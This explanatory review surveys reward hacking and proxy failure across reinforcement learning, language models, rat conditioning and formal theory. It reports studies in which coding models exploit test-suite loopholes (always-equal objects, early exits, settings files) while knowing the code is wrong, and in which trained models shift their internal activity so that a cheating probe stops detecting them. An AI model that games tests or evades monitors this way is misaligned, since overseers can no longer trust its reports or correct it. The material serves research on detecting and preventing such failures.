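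A third position is that if future agents learn as brains do, their reward functions will largely determine what they come to want. The human brain arguably has a reward function in its innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. A board-game program such as AlphaZero becomes very good at winning if it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and very good at losing if the designer swaps the signs. Textbooks mostly cover how to maximise a given reward, so supporters of this view want a separate research field for designing reward functions. They hope to learn from the human case, where innate drives at least sometimes lead to compassion.

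This is compatible with much of Turner's argument. A reward function can determine what an agent wants without making it want reward. For example, someone whose innate drives gave them a taste for sugar wants cake, not activity in the hypothalamus. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably a designer can predict what an agent will want from its reward function. AlphaZero is a favourable example, because winning under the rules is exactly what its designers wanted.

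### An agent that learned its caregiver's reward

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied what happens when the source of a reward disappears. Their agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, after which a new grid appeared. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each.

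An ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the square. This was the right response to its new rewards, since moving forward was now penalized and brought no benefit. But it doesn't show that the agent had been pursuing the caregiver's reward, because continued training would have removed a habit too. In another test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner froze an agent that had trained with one obstacle and put it in grids with five. It still sometimes succeeded without receiving any reward, as Turner's account predicts.

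A second kind of agent trained an extra network to predict the caregiver's reward for each state and action. When the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the reward, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning from predicted rewards alone. After further training on them in the five-obstacle grids, it did significantly better than the frozen agent. It didn't differ significantly from an agent that still received the real reward, although ten runs per method may have been too few to detect a small difference.

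The method failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predictor on a twelfth of the data. The predicted reward rose during further training, but the agent reached the square less often and learned to move in loops. In the main experiments, each doubling of the data cut the predictor's squared error about tenfold. If that trend held down to a twelfth of the data, the error would be nearly 4,000 times larger.

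Even a small error can cause a loop. Suppose reaching the square takes five moves, four of them forward. The agent gains 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, or 0.044 per move. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.05 for turning on the spot, which carries no penalty, then spinning yields more reward per move than going to the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this reward hacking, and it is the same kind of loop as the one around the landmark. The loop isn't evidence that the policy represents the reward. The agent as a whole contains a model of the caregiver's reward, but it uses it to train the policy, not to choose actions, so its loops could be habits that a faulty reward produced.

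Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also had a caregiver reward an agent when a second player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. They note that if the caregiver had instead rewarded the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal. A designer who rewards a landmark likewise risks teaching the agent to pursue the landmark for its own sake.

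### A model that learned to predict its tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for a representation of the evaluator in language models that write code. They trained models including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a settings file that changes how the tests run. A complete test suite measured true performance but was not used in training. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

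During training, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Their judgements of whether a reply showed each ability agreed with human judgements in 92% of audited cases.

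| Measure | Training step at which it crossed its threshold |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Showing all three abilities on the same hack | 124 |
| Hacking in at least 25% of its own answers | 164 |

The researchers call this set of abilities PRIME, after the initials of the paper's title, and propose it as an early warning of reward hacking. Among versions of the model that hacked in fewer than 5% of their answers, those with low combined scores hacked in about 5% of answers 20 training steps later, while those with high scores hacked in 37%. This comparison controls for the current rate of hacking but not for how long the model had trained. High-scoring versions probably came from later in training, so the step number alone might predict much of the difference.

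The order of events is also less clear than the table suggests. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, the model was already using the equality trick at step 40, apparently believing that it solved the problem. By step 140, the model recognised that the trick didn't sort the list as asked, but submitted it because it would pass the tests. The abilities therefore came before frequent hacking, but not before the first hacks. The model may have found a trick by chance, repeated it because it was rewarded, and only later become able to explain it, which would fit Turner's account well.

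To see whether the model had merely memorised tricks, the researchers changed the reward at step 180, when about 40% of the model's answers were hacks. For each of three copies of the model, they closed two loopholes and left a different one open. Sixty steps later, the trick that still worked made up 85% to 91% of each copy's hacks. The model's ability to explain that trick rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the trick did.

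They switched another copy to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the original reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The agent had therefore kept its ability to exploit the old reward while behaving well under the better one.

These experiments are similar to moving the robot's beacon, but the researchers didn't tell the model about the changes, and it kept training throughout. Ordinary reinforcement would also shift a model towards the only trick that still earned reward, and a suppressed habit can return quickly. A sharper experiment would be to freeze the model's weights, tell it that the tests now catch the equality trick, and check whether it switches to another.

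The best evidence that the representation affects behaviour comes from an experiment on the network's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues found directions in that activity that corresponded to the three abilities, and removed them while the model worked. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, while coding accuracy without the tests fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also increased ordinary failures, so the researchers don't present it as a clean fix.

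In these results, the model comes closer to pursuing the signal than a robot with a fixed habit does, because its choices seem to depend partly on a prediction of what the tests will accept. The results don't establish that it values passing for its own sake, which Turner denies. A model could use the same prediction because it treats passing as part of the job. The study covers only coding, with three known loopholes, and its questions draw the model's attention to the tests. The model explained loopholes more often when asked than in its own reasoning, so its answers may overstate how much it thinks about the tests while writing code.

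### Rats that approach the lever

Animal researchers have long had a way to test whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. The signals in these experiments evolved rather than being designed, but the logic of the test also applies to learning agents.

In the usual experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage for about eight seconds, and food then arrives in a tray elsewhere. The rat gets the food whatever it does. Some rats go to the tray and wait, which psychologists call goal-tracking. Others approach the lever and sniff, press or bite it, which is called sign-tracking. Approaching a cue is often useful in nature because it tends to bring an animal close to the reward, but in this experiment the cue and the reward are in different places.

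In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled data on 1,878 rats and scored each one from −1 for pure goal-tracking to +1 for pure sign-tracking. The score averages three comparisons between lever and tray: the number of contacts, the share of trials with a contact, and the time to the first contact. Suppose a rat presses the lever 30 times and enters the tray 10 times. It touches the lever on 90% of trials and the tray on 40%, and takes two seconds to reach the lever and six to reach the tray. Each comparison gives 0.5, so the rat scores 0.5, the minimum for Meyer and colleagues to class it as a sign-tracker.

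Researchers describe a cue as having incentive salience if it attracts the animal, if the animal will work to obtain it, and if it prompts the animal to seek the reward. The animal's willingness to work for the cue matters most for whether an agent pursues a signal. An animal that learns a new action just to make a cue such as a lever appear is doing more than repeating an old habit.

*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) reports a test of whether sign-tracking depends on how much the rat values the reward. The researchers trained 48 rats with a lever and sugar water. Half then drank sugar water in their home cages and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The others had the same drink and injection on different days. All the rats then saw the lever again without sugar water, so they couldn't learn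 from tasting it that it had become unpleasant.

Rats that associated the sugar water with illness drank much less of it. In the lever test, they tended to visit the tray less than before, but they pressed the lever more. Among the rats that Morrison and colleagues classed as sign-trackers, neither behaviour changed significantly.

However, they split the group at its median score of −0.466, so their sign-trackers included many rats that visited the tray more than the lever. Meyer and colleagues would have classed some of them as intermediate. The finding for sign-trackers also rests on the absence of a significant change in 12 rats. Even so, these rats kept visiting the tray as well as the lever, which suggests that visits to the goal can also be insensitive to the food's value, and so an observer can't infer what an animal is pursuing just from where it goes.

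Derman, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Sign-tracking is an expectancy-mediated behavior that relies on prediction error mechanisms*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, sign-tracking fell when the food lost its value, so it seems to depend on an expectation of that food. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* objects that these experiments had no goal-trackers for comparison. The rats could therefore have been sensitive to the food's loss of value, but less so than goal-trackers.

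The amount of training and the method of devaluation may explain much of the conflict. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) varied both in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*. They devalued the food either by letting rats eat their fill of it just before the test or by pairing it with illness days earlier. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* describes a stronger treatment, with four or five pairings of food and illness in the test cage.

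| Experiment | How the food lost value | Did sign-tracking fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Illness in the home cage, one pairing | No |
| Keefer and colleagues, after 5 training sessions | Eating to fullness | No |
| Keefer and colleagues, after 17 sessions | Eating to fullness | Yes |
| Keefer and colleagues, after 17 sessions | Illness in the home cage, two pairings | No |
| *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling* | Illness in the test cage, four or five pairings | Yes |

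Goal-trackers responded to the change in every condition that Keefer and colleagues tested. Sign-tracking seems less sensitive to the value of the food than goal-tracking, but not independent of it. A full rat doesn't have to infer that it doesn't want more food, whereas a rat that was ill two days ago has to connect the illness with the lever. Testing an artificial agent raises the same problem. An agent that ignores a notice that the signal has moved may have a habit, or it may have failed to work out what the notice implies.

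Signals of reward can distract people too. González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)*, used a task where people search for a diamond among circles and earn more points for faster answers. One circle is sometimes coloured, and one of the colours means that the points for that trial are multiplied by ten. Looking at the circle doesn't help to find the diamond, yet people typically answer more slowly when that colour appears, which is when a delay loses them the most points. At 0.1 points per millisecond, a delay of 20 milliseconds loses 2 points on an ordinary trial and 20 on a high-value one.

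### Dopamine as a lesson or as a motive

A dispute about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, closely resembles the one about reward. On one account, a burst of dopamine acts as a temporal-difference error. The burst first occurs when food arrives, then shifts to when the lever appears as the rat learns that the lever predicts food. It drives learning, which changes what the rat does in future. On the other account, dopamine gives the lever incentive salience, which makes the rat want to approach it now.

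In *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) review the evidence and favour incentive salience. Sign-trackers have a dopamine surge when the lever appears, while goal-trackers have little or none, although both learn equally well that food is coming. Blocking dopamine disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but leaves goal-tracking intact. Raising dopamine can also make an animal immediately want a cue that it previously found strongly unpleasant. This last result is the hardest to explain if dopamine only drives learning, because the animal has had no new experience to learn from.

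The difference between the two kinds of rat is less decisive. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* reproduces it in a model based entirely on prediction errors, with one prediction tied to the lever and another to the tray. In simulated sign-trackers the lever's prediction dominates, which produces a larger error signal when the lever appears. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) studied 129 men with eye-tracking and brain imaging and found a related pattern, with a reward prediction error signal in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers.

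Heck and colleagues describe a compromise in which the prediction error both teaches the animal about the cue and makes the cue attractive, mainly in sign-trackers. If that is right, sign-tracking is only a rough comparison for agents trained with the update Turner discusses, because reward changes their network but does not directly affect their next action. The precision signal in the simulated foraging animal is closer to sign-tracking, because it immediately gave the animal's most urgent need more weight in its planning.

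## Which of these failures are cases of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law covers most of the failures in which training or selection pushed a signal up, such as the loop around the landmark and the collapse in accuracy as a model's certainty rose. It doesn't cover the robot that gave its camera too much weight, because nothing in that example optimised the signal. Whether it covers some other cases depends on what counts as optimisation.

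Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants, which a school that uses exam marks as a proxy for learning could run into as follows:

- Regressional. The school gives a prize for the highest mark. The winner probably had good luck as well as good knowledge, so the mark overstates what the winner knows.
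- Extremal. Marks track learning among ordinary pupils, but the very highest marks go to pupils who memorised past papers. The relationship held only in the range that the school had observed.
- Causal. The school itself acts in a way that breaks the link between marks and learning, for example by teaching exam technique or by simply changing the marks.
- Adversarial. Someone with a different goal exploits the marks, such as a pupil who cheats to win the prize.

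Regressional and extremal effects can occur through selection alone (picking high scorers from what already exists). Causal and adversarial effects usually involve someone changing the situation.

### What selection does when the signal is noisy

Suppose the parcel robot has 1,000 stored notes, whose value for the task follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It ranks them by

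signal = value + error

where the error is independent of the value and has the same variance. The signal then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning note's signal averages 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of that on average. The winner's value is therefore about 2.3.

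| Notes to choose from | Winner's signal | Winner's value | Value of the best note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the store grows, the signal increasingly overstates the value of the highest-scoring note, but that note's value keeps rising too. Manheim and Garrabrant call this overstatement unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless in this form, since a designer who expects it can halve the winning score. It becomes serious if a few errors are enormous, because the highest-scoring note is then usually the one with the largest error, and its value may be no better than average.

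### A dog that presses the barometer

An agent can also misuse a signal that nobody designed as a reward. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a dog decides whether to wear its coat on a walk. The reward is 8 for going without a coat in the sun, 4 for wearing it in the rain, and −8 for either mismatch. The dog sees a barometer that reads the pressure correctly 90% of the time, and high pressure brings sun 90% of the time. The dog can also wait for a new reading or press a button that sets the next reading to high, each with a penalty of 1. In the first experiment, the pressure is equally likely to be high or low at each step.

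After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and leaving without a coat is worth 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, a high reading carries no information, so the chance of sun is 50% and leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each, with the pressure hidden. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, always learned to wait for a high reading, and averaged 4.15. A deep Q-network, which learns from a replay buffer, always learned to press the button when the reading was low and then leave without a coat, and averaged 2.05. Ashton suggests that the buffer mixed genuine high readings with ones the dog had produced, because the stored state doesn't show whether the dog had pressed the button. Ashton didn't test this explanation, and the two algorithms differ in other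 ways.

Ashton classifies the failure as metric manipulation, a causal effect in which someone sets the metric directly. The reward was correct, but the agent treated something that predicts reward as if it caused reward.

### Sorting the earlier failures

| Failure | Closest variant | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Looping around a landmark | Adversarial | Good |
| Covering dirt with rugs | Adversarial | Good |
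| H59 claiming other rules' discoveries | Adversarial | Good, if selection favoured it |
| Watching a noisy television | Extremal | Good |
| Growing certainty with falling accuracy | Extremal | Good |
| Replaying a coin toss too often | Regressional | Partial |
| Braking because the brake light is on | Causal | Partial |
| AM's decline outside set theory | Extremal | Poor |
| Overvaluing a gamble after biased replay | None | – |
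| Trusting a camera too much | None | – |

The landmark and the rugs are what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people in colonial India to breed them. An agent that steps off the landmark so that it can step back on does much the same. Manheim and Garrabrant class cobra effects as adversarial, which is an awkward word here because it implies an agent with goals of its own. If training only gave the agent a habit, then the training procedure, rather than the agent, exploited the bonus. Ashton classes most known failures of this kind as causal instead, so even people who use these categories apply them differently.

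Prioritised replay has two separate problems. The first is that ranking transitions by the size of their error selects for noise as well as for errors that training can remove, so the agent wastes samples on the coin toss. This is a regressional case of Goodhart's law, even though the agent gains nothing from a high priority. The second is the inflated value of the gamble, which is an ordinary sampling bias, since a buffer fault that duplicated payouts at random would also cause it.

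The brake light matches Goodhart's original wording, in which a regularity collapses under pressure "for control purposes". The light stops predicting when to brake once a policy uses it to control the car. But the designer never used the light as a measure of good driving, and training didn't push the policy to switch it on.

AM's decline outside set theory looks like an extremal effect, but nothing shows that choosing high-priority tasks led it out of set theory. A program that chose tasks at random might have left too.

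The robot's camera failure is not a case of Goodhart's law, because no selection or training acted on the camera setting and the first reading already had too much influence. Nor is it a case of Goodhart's law when a similarity score misses a nut allergy after someone asks for a macaron recipe. The score was never a good guide for that request, so there was no relationship between score and relevance for optimisation to weaken.

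A practical test for a Goodhart effect is to vary the optimization pressure on the signal and keep everything else fixed. If the effect is present, the gap between the signal and its target should grow with more training or stricter selection.

### Why a completely safe proxy is rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of doing harm. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and *J*₂ its expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

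*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy score and makes the true result worse. The rugs in Osei's gridworld meet this definition, since covering dirt did slightly better on the sensor than using the bin, but worse on the true score.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because no room is worth more than another.

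That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

The general argument is similar. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Rescale the returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that follows the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise the worst, scores λ on both rewards. If another policy scores 0.4 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward, a mixture with λ = 0.55 scores higher than it on the proxy and lower on the true reward. That makes the pair hackable, which contradicts the assumption. An unhackable pair must therefore give every policy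 the same rescaled score on both rewards.

The mixture requires an agent that picks one policy at the start and sticks to it. Skalse and colleagues use a longer proof to reach the same conclusion for agents whose choices depend only on the current state. Among all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward keeps the ranking the same.

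The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable if it misranks two terrible policies by a tiny margin, even if training would never visit either. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable pairs always exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies. Their result therefore shows that almost no proxy is completely guaranteed against hacking, but it doesn't establish how much harm a typical proxy does.

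### Why the true reward rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain a common pattern in which optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts. For example, a robot works up to nine hours a day. Sweeping a floor takes three hours and washing a window takes one. The designer values floors and windows equally but rewards only floors.

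| Schedule | Hours | Proxy (floors) | True reward (floors + windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 floor, 3 windows | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 floors, 3 windows | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 floors, no windows | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The robot uses its spare time for the second floor, so both rewards rise. It then has no spare time left, so doing the third floor means doing three fewer windows.

Karwowski and colleagues describe every policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, like the nine-hour limit. They model training as steepest ascent, in which the policy moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a wall and then slides along it.

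If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the region, the true reward rises until the path reaches the first wall, where the path may turn away from the true reward. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

The early-stopping rule requires the designer to give an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. A step is safe for every true reward within that limit if it makes an angle of at most 90° − θ with the proxy's direction. Training therefore stops when

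gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

In the example, the two rewards are 45° apart. The first stretch of the path runs in the proxy's direction, but the stretch along the wall is about 72° from it, so the rule stops at two floors and three windows. This is the best point on the path, although washing nine windows would have earned 9. The rule is also cautious. If the designer had cared only about floors but had still set θ to 45°, the agent would have cleaned two floors instead of three.

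Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real designer's proxy fails. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The experimenters knew the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A designer would have to estimate an upper limit for it, and if that limit is too low, early stopping is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

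Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al. both assume that the proxy is a fixed reward for states and actions, so their results apply directly to a landmark bonus or a dirt sensor. A curiosity bonus changes as the agent learns, and self-certainty changes with the model that computes it, so neither theory covers them without further work.

### Staying near behaviour the designer knows

A designer usually chooses a proxy because it works for familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. It starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

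In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for journey time when everyone drives normally. The autonomous cars, optimised for average speed, blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the floor-sweeping robot starts with one floor and three windows, moving to the proxy's optimum lowers the true reward from 4 to 3, which counts as hacking. If it starts with one floor and one window, the same move raises the true reward from 2 to 3, which does not count as hacking under this definition, even though the two rewards still rank some schedules differently.

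Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If *r* is the correlation and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)]

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the new visit frequency to the old one, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. A policy that makes only half of the base policy's visits, but makes each of those twice as often, has a χ² of 1.

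The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The square-root term is the most the remainder can add to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The bound gives no guarantee at all for a policy that does something the base policy never did.

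Methods for training language models commonly limit how much the new policy's choice of action can differ from the old policy's in each state. This can fail because small differences add up over many steps. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance per step of going through a one-way door, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The two policies choose almost the same actions, but after 100 steps the base policy has a 10% chance of being behind the door and the new policy has a 63% chance. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time because the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

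The table compares penalties based on χ² in four environments. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
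| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on states and actions did best among the proxy-trained policies shown, and the difference was largest for glucose. A penalty on states alone did worse in the traffic simulation, at −2.18, so the advantage isn't guaranteed. Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, but Laidlaw and colleagues report that their penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths.

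When a chatbot gives a single answer, the whole answer counts as one action, so the distinction between states and actions disappears. In the chatbot test, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the standard penalty scored 16.81. This difference of 0.13 is weak evidence for changing the standard method, whose results varied by 0.27 between runs.

### One mechanism or several?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that failures like these share one mechanism across neuroscience, economics, ecology and machine learning, which they call proxy failure. They argue that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, but that the failure is often partial.

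In a response published by the journal, *Reductionism and Proxy Failure* (Sadri and Paknezhad, 2024) extends the idea to drug discovery that starts from a single biological target. Kurth-Nelson (2024) argues in another response that proxy failure requires a target and an agent that optimises an approximation of it. By that standard, the miscalibrated camera doesn't qualify. Kurth-Nelson also argues that a diverse pool of agents makes proxy failure less harmful. Another commentator disputes the ecological examples, including the peacock's tail.

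Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, makes the more basic objection that the account is not general enough. Pernu regards proxy failure as a feature of all adaptive control, and argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view the observer takes. EURISKO's odd warships fit this point, because they succeeded in the tournament but would have failed in a navy.

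Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, reply that the commentaries confirmed their main claim, and they suggest a new field called "proxynomics". New examples from other disciplines show that the pattern is widespread, but they are weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because cases with different causes can show the same pattern. The causes matter to a designer because they call for different repairs. For instance, averaging several independent scores reduces a regressional error, but it wouldn't have stopped H59. Stopping H59 required a part of the code that it couldn't change.

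In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adopts the term "proxy failure" and asks when it must happen. Neth starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) about proxies that omit some of the features that matter. If every feature uses up limited resources, maximising the proxy drives each omitted feature to its lowest possible value, which is why the floor-sweeping robot washes no windows.

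Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition under which the true reward falls arbitrarily low, provided some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that a real feature may have a minimum. For example, the number of windows can't go below zero. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail under such measures too.

Neth's replacement condition requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If both are true, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. The condition holds for a robot that starts with one floor and three windows, because no schedule without windows is worth more than 3. It does not hold for a robot that starts with one floor and one window.

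This condition is easier to check against a real case, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The theorem already establishes that the windows will go to zero, so the condition only adds that having no windows is worse than the present situation. The result also concerns the long run, not how soon the decline begins. It fits the noisy television well, because time spent watching is time not spent on the task. It fits self-certainty less well, because a model can become more confident without giving up correct answers.

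Neth suggests, among other remedies, stopping whenever the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires less information than Karwowski and colleagues' rule, because the designer needs to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not the angle between the rewards. It would have prevented most of the accuracy loss from self-certainty training, provided the designer had a few problems with known answers to check against.

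### When optimising a signal helps

Optimisation often makes a proxy less accurate without making the outcome worse. For example, the winning note was worth more when the robot had more notes to choose from, and the true reward didn't fall in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. A designer can also use a proxy to counter reward hacking.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a probe, a simple detector that reads a concept such as cheating from a network's internal activity. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a cost from the reward when the probe detects the unwanted concept:

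new reward = task reward − λ × probe cost

They report that this can suppress reward hacking while preserving performance on honest solutions, and that the effect extends to another task. Because the probe score is a proxy for hacking, training could lower it either by making the model hack less or by changing the model's internal activity so that the probe no longer detects the hacks.

The choice of update affects which of these happens. One part of the update makes answers with a high probe score less likely. Another part, which the designer can switch off, changes the model's internal activity so that the same answer gets a lower probe score. When Fel and colleagues left the second part on, hacking still fell, but the original probe became much less reliable. The probe remained largely reliable when they switched that part off, though the model can still learn to evade it because its internal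 activity keeps changing during training.

A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could usually detect the concept again. The information had often moved to a different direction in the network's activity, but in other cases it disappeared from the layer or remained in a form that a linear probe can't read. Fel and colleagues caution that other kinds of evasion may occur in different settings or larger models. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which could be hard to find if the remaining hacks are rare.

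Keeping the detector fixed worked well in another of their experiments, on harmful answers. At the same level of usefulness, a direction measured in a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmfulness more than probes that they kept updating. But with self-certainty, the frozen copy was easier to exploit, at least at first, so neither a fixed nor an updated detector is safe for every signal.
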